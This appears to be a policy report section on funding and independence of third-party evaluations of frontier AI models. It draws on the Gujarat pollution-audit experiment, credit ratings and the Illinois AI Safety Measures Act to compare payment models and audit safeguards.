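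Kalkar and colleagues describe independent evaluation as relying on the goodwill of a small group of companies. The Illinois law will change this for audits. From 2028, it will require large developers to have an auditor, though they will still be able to choose which one.

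## Who should pay, and how payment affects independence

A developer that pays for a reliable evaluation gets only part of the benefit, because customers, regulators and competitors can use the published results too. Esposito and Zhang argue that private buyers therefore spend too little on benchmarks.

### Why private buyers may pay for too little

In their model, *I* is the amount invested in a benchmark and *B* is its validity, meaning how much its scores reveal about the models. *V*(*B*) is what that validity is worth to everyone, and *C*(*I*) is the cost. For society as a whole, the best level of investment is the one where a little more would bring exactly as much benefit as it costs:

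$$V'(B)\,\frac{\partial B}{\partial I} = C'(I)$$

A private producer receives only a share *α* of the benefit, so it stops investing when

$$\alpha\,V'(B)\,\frac{\partial B}{\partial I} = C'(I)$$

A company producing a test suite stops spending when another dollar would bring it less than a dollar in benefit. Because each further dollar brings less benefit than the one before, a company that receives only part of the total benefit stops too early. Suppose that spending *I* million dollars on a test suite is worth 4√*I* million dollars to everyone together. The best amount to spend is $4 million, which brings $8 million in benefits. A company that receives half the benefit would spend only $1 million, and one that receives a quarter would spend $250,000.

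Esposito and Zhang assume that *α* is below one but don't estimate it, and it probably varies a lot from test to test. When an airline tests its own booking agent, *α* is close to one, because the airline bears most of the cost of wrong cancellations. It is much lower for a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, since most of the victims would have no connection to the developer. The argument for outside funding is therefore much stronger for tests of public dangers than for ordinary product testing.

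More money doesn't help if it pays for the wrong tests, and developers gain from influencing what a benchmark measures when scores affect sales or regulation. Suppose model A scores 90 on coding and 50 on medicine, while model B scores 70 and 74. With equal weights, B leads 72 to 70. If coding counts for 70%, A leads 78 to 71, although nobody has falsified a result. Esposito and Zhang think that influencing which questions are included may matter more in practice than influencing the weights. They expect the market to produce too few independent benchmarks and too many that favor whoever paid for them.

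### The case for charging developers

Developers create the risk and earn the revenue, which is a reason to charge them for evaluations even if the public also benefits. Charging them puts the cost of testing into the price of their models, instead of passing it to taxpayers who may never use those models.

Developers are also best placed to do much of the evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum points out that their internal teams know the systems and development processes in depth, and it leaves developers to decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders. It calls for "sustainable funding models" for outside assessors but doesn't say who should pay.

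Whether the developer chooses the assessor matters more for some jobs than for others. The Forum distinguishes three jobs: adding expertise the developer lacks, testing a model with different methods, and confirming the developer's own conclusions. A developer that needs a virologist's expertise has good reason to hire a competent one, but a developer that needs someone to confirm that its model is safe may prefer an assessor who is easy to satisfy.

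Buck, who works at Redwood Research, distinguishes producing facts about a model from analysing whether they support a conclusion. He expects developers to produce most of the relevant facts. If he is right, developers could pay for most of the testing directly, and independent funding could go mainly to reviewing the evidence. Developers could also pay for the review, as long as someone else chose the reviewer.

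### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on separating who pays an auditor from who chooses the auditor comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire and pay an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution and reports to the factory and the regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories paid only about $480 per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about $800. Many auditors were apparently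 skipping measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each factory an auditor by chance, and the factory had to use it.
2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a pool of money raised for the study, not from the factory.
3. **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, typically about ten days later.
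4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of factories under the ordinary system, without warning their auditors. Those auditors had reported 93% of airborne particle readings as within the legal limit and 73% as just below it (75% to 100% of the limit). The colleges' checks found 59% of readings above the limit and only 19% just below it. The auditors were evidently inventing results low enough to pass but not so low that they stood out.

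The table gives the results for all eight pollutants, calculated from the study's estimates.

| Readings within the legal limit | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them. For airborne particles, auditors still reported 39% of readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

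Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at factories in the new system than at factories in the old one. The improvement therefore can't be due only to more honest firms joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at control factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few control factories had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

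### Why the experiment cannot isolate payment

Every factory in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the changes separately, and they argue that some would fail alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would win clients even with central payment. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, a randomly assigned auditor might still invent the readings.

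Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, but the researchers didn't assign them at random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump. The experiment doesn't show what central payment would achieve by itself.

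Applying the package to AI would also be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, while *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on safety evaluations of frontier models. Assigning evaluators at random achieves little if only two organisations can do the job. The factory auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants with the same equipment, whereas two AI evaluators may disagree in good faith about what to test.

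Back-checks are probably the easiest part to copy. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the tests, repeating each one enough times to tell a false report from ordinary variation in the model's behaviour.

### Credit ratings

Evidence from finance also suggests that payment affects judgement. A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues summarise a study by Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

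That is what we would expect if agencies favour valuable clients. The comparison uses ratings of the same companies, so it can't be explained by agencies rating different companies. But nobody assigned the business at random, and companies that bring in more fees may also be harder to rate. Investors have interests too, since those who already own a company's bonds may prefer a high rating.

### Comparing the ways to pay

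The table shows the usual form of each arrangement. A law or contract can change the details.

| Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | Who sets the scope | Who can end the contract | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, directly | Developer | Developer, after negotiation | Developer | The evaluator softens findings to keep the client |
| Developers, through a pooled fund | Fund | Fund | Fund | Contributors control the fund or leave it |
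| Developers, through regulatory fees | Regulator | Regulator, within the law | Regulator | The regulator lacks experts or becomes too close to the companies |
| Taxpayers | Government | Government | Government | Budgets and priorities change with politics |
| Philanthropic donors | Donor | Evaluator, with the donor's agreement | Donor, usually by not renewing a grant | The money is unpredictable and the evaluator can't demand access |
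| Insurers | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer | Tests ignore harm the policy doesn't cover |
| Customers | Customer or group of customers | Customer | Customer | Everyone waits for someone else to pay |

**Direct payment by the developer** gives evaluators a reason to avoid criticism that could lose them the next contract. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $100,000 a year from a client and hopes to keep the client for five more years. If a critical report would reduce the chance of that from 90% to 50%, it would cost the evaluator $200,000 in expected profit, twice what it earns from this year's work. Tech Policy Press cites Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

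Changing who pays removes the pressure over fees, but even an evaluator that takes no money may hold back if it needs the developer's permission to test the next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes this as an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could end the cooperation. In a discussion with Buck, a commenter described the choice as one between access and integrity. Buck replied that losing official relationships with developers would set Redwood back but not threaten its existence, because most of its work doesn't depend on them.

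**A pooled fund** lets developers pay for assessments without choosing the assessors. The AI Assessment Fund, which Tech Policy Press proposed in July 2025, would collect perhaps 0.05% of each leading company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference.

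Companies have pooled money for inspections before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of the TÜV testing organisations. But the AI fund would have few contributors, so each could seriously damage it by leaving. The proposal suggests that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the initial funding, which would give the companies under assessment a large role in writing the rules. Revenue or total computing costs might be a fairer basis for contributions than capital spending, because a developer that rents its computers may have little capital spending.

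**Regulatory fees** solve the problem of contributors leaving, because companies must pay to operate legally. The regulator can hire evaluators or run the tests itself. Its income may still depend on a handful of companies, so it is safer for the law to set the fees by formula than to let the companies negotiate them.

**Taxes** fit the public-goods argument most directly, since everyone who benefits contributes. They can also pay for tests that no developer wants. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. However, an evaluator that is independent of companies can still face political pressure, and governments rarely publish their assessments in detail. A government institute that tests models by voluntary agreement also needs the developers' goodwill.

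Philanthropy can start work quickly and support methods that nobody else will buy yet, but a donor can't make a developer open its systems. An evaluator could respond by giving low scores to companies that withhold information. According to Buck, AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers' safety practices, gave Google a poor security rating partly because the company had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible.

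**Insurers** want to know the true risk because they pay when something goes wrong. They could require an evaluation before selling a policy, or charge lower premiums to companies that pass one. But if a policy pays out at most $500 million and an accident would cost $10 billion, a test that lowers the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points saves the insurer $500,000 on average and society $10 million. The insurer would pay for far too little testing, as in Esposito and Zhang's model with an *α* of 5%. Tech Policy Press adds that AI risks are hard to insure because they may be global and affect many policyholders at once, and that developers have little reason to buy cover without clear legal liability.

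Customers want tests that match their own use, but they have trouble sharing the cost. Suppose 1,000 companies would each gain $2,000 from a $500,000 evaluation. They could split the bill for $500 each, but none would buy the evaluation alone and each would prefer to let the others pay. A large buyer such as a government can avoid this problem by making an evaluation a condition of its contracts.

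### Proposals for keeping paid evaluators independent

*Frontier AI Auditing* doesn't recommend any of these payment models, because it finds too little evidence on which would work best for AI. It considers payment by insurers or regulators especially worth studying. In the meantime, it proposes safeguards that could apply whoever pays:

- Auditors disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard terms of engagement stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.
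- People wait for a period before moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction.
- A nonprofit body checks the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

The last idea comes from US accounting. After a 2002 reform, a nonprofit corporation began deciding who may audit public companies, investigating auditors and fining them. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the reform didn't include this.

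Evaluators have also proposed rules for themselves. According to Dave and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for independent evaluation cover access to models, contingent pay and recusal. Contingent pay depends on the result, such as a bonus when a model passes. Recusal means someone with a conflict of interest, such as shares in the developer, stays out of the evaluation. Such rules deal with the most obvious conflicts, but an evaluator paid a fixed fee may still worry about its next contract.

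### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois has turned some of these ideas into law through the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The state Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). California and New York have similar safety laws, but only Illinois requires an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

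The duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Act says three things about payment:

- The developer may pay the auditor.
- Neither may have a financial interest in the other.
- Neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's results.

The auditor's report must also list the people involved, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them.

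These rules forbid a success fee but let the developer choose its auditor. The Act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client or require developers to rotate auditors. It also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor that sells the developer other services would qualify. The state collects fees from large developers, but these pay for administering the Act, not for the audits.

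In several ways, the Illinois system is closer to Gujarat's old system than to the new one.

| | Gujarat, ordinary system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Factory | Researchers, by chance | Developer |
| Who pays | Factory | Central pool | Developer |
| Fee | Negotiated | Fixed, later tied to accuracy | Negotiated, but not tied to results |
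| Limit on repeat audits | Three years in a row | Assigned by chance each year | None |
| Independent back-checks | None | 20% of readings | None required |

Illinois's audit rules have some advantages over Gujarat's. Developers must give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents they publish. Developers must also publish the auditor's report within 30 days, so other experts can criticise it. In Gujarat, the regulator barely looked at the reports because it assumed they were inaccurate.

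But the developer can redact the report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It can also restrict auditors' notes and make them work on its premises. Most importantly, the developer writes the safety framework that the auditor checks. The framework must cover certain topics, such as how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, but the developer sets its own thresholds and could pass the audit with lenient ones. The audit also doesn't have to include any new tests of the developer's models.

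### Whether mandatory audits are worth their cost

The value of a passed audit depends on how often auditors pass companies that should fail. If a share *p* of companies comply, auditors pass all of those, and they also pass a share *f* of the others, then the chance that a company with a pass really complies is

$$P(\text{complies}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{p}{p + f\,(1-p)}$$

For the readings in Gujarat, *f* was about 65% under the ordinary system. Someone who knew that 56% of readings were within the limits could be only 66% sure that a reading the auditor had passed was within them. Under the new system, *f* was about 14%, and a pass raised confidence from 61% to 92%. The new audits cost about $900 each instead of $480. If back-checking a fifth of the work added another $180 per audit, they cost a little more than twice as much, but a pass raised confidence by three times as much.

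The auditor's fee is unlikely to be a heavy burden for a large AI developer. Six people working for three months at METR's advertised salaries would earn about $430,000 to $750,000, or roughly 0.1% of $500 million in revenue. Ten such audits a year would take 15 person-years of work, about 5% of the capacity of a profession of 300 people. Deeper audits would take much more of that capacity, and the developer's own staff would also have to spend time on them.

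The greater danger is that an audit reassures people without good reason. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a legal requirement can increase demand faster than the supply of qualified auditors and encourage firms to produce low-quality audits. Customers and officials may then rely on a passed audit and look less closely themselves. A requirement that covered small companies could also discourage some from launching products, although Illinois avoids this with its revenue threshold.

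Penalties in Illinois are modest for companies of this size. Levi and colleagues report a maximum of $1 million for a first violation, including failing to have an audit done, and $3 million for each later one. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that does poor work.

Back-checks would be a fairly cheap improvement. Repeating a random fifth of the audit in the example would add about $90,000 to $150,000 in salaries. The first auditor might also be more careful, knowing that someone could repeat any part of the work. Illinois would probably have to amend the law to do this well, because the Act entitles the state only to a redacted copy of the auditor's report.
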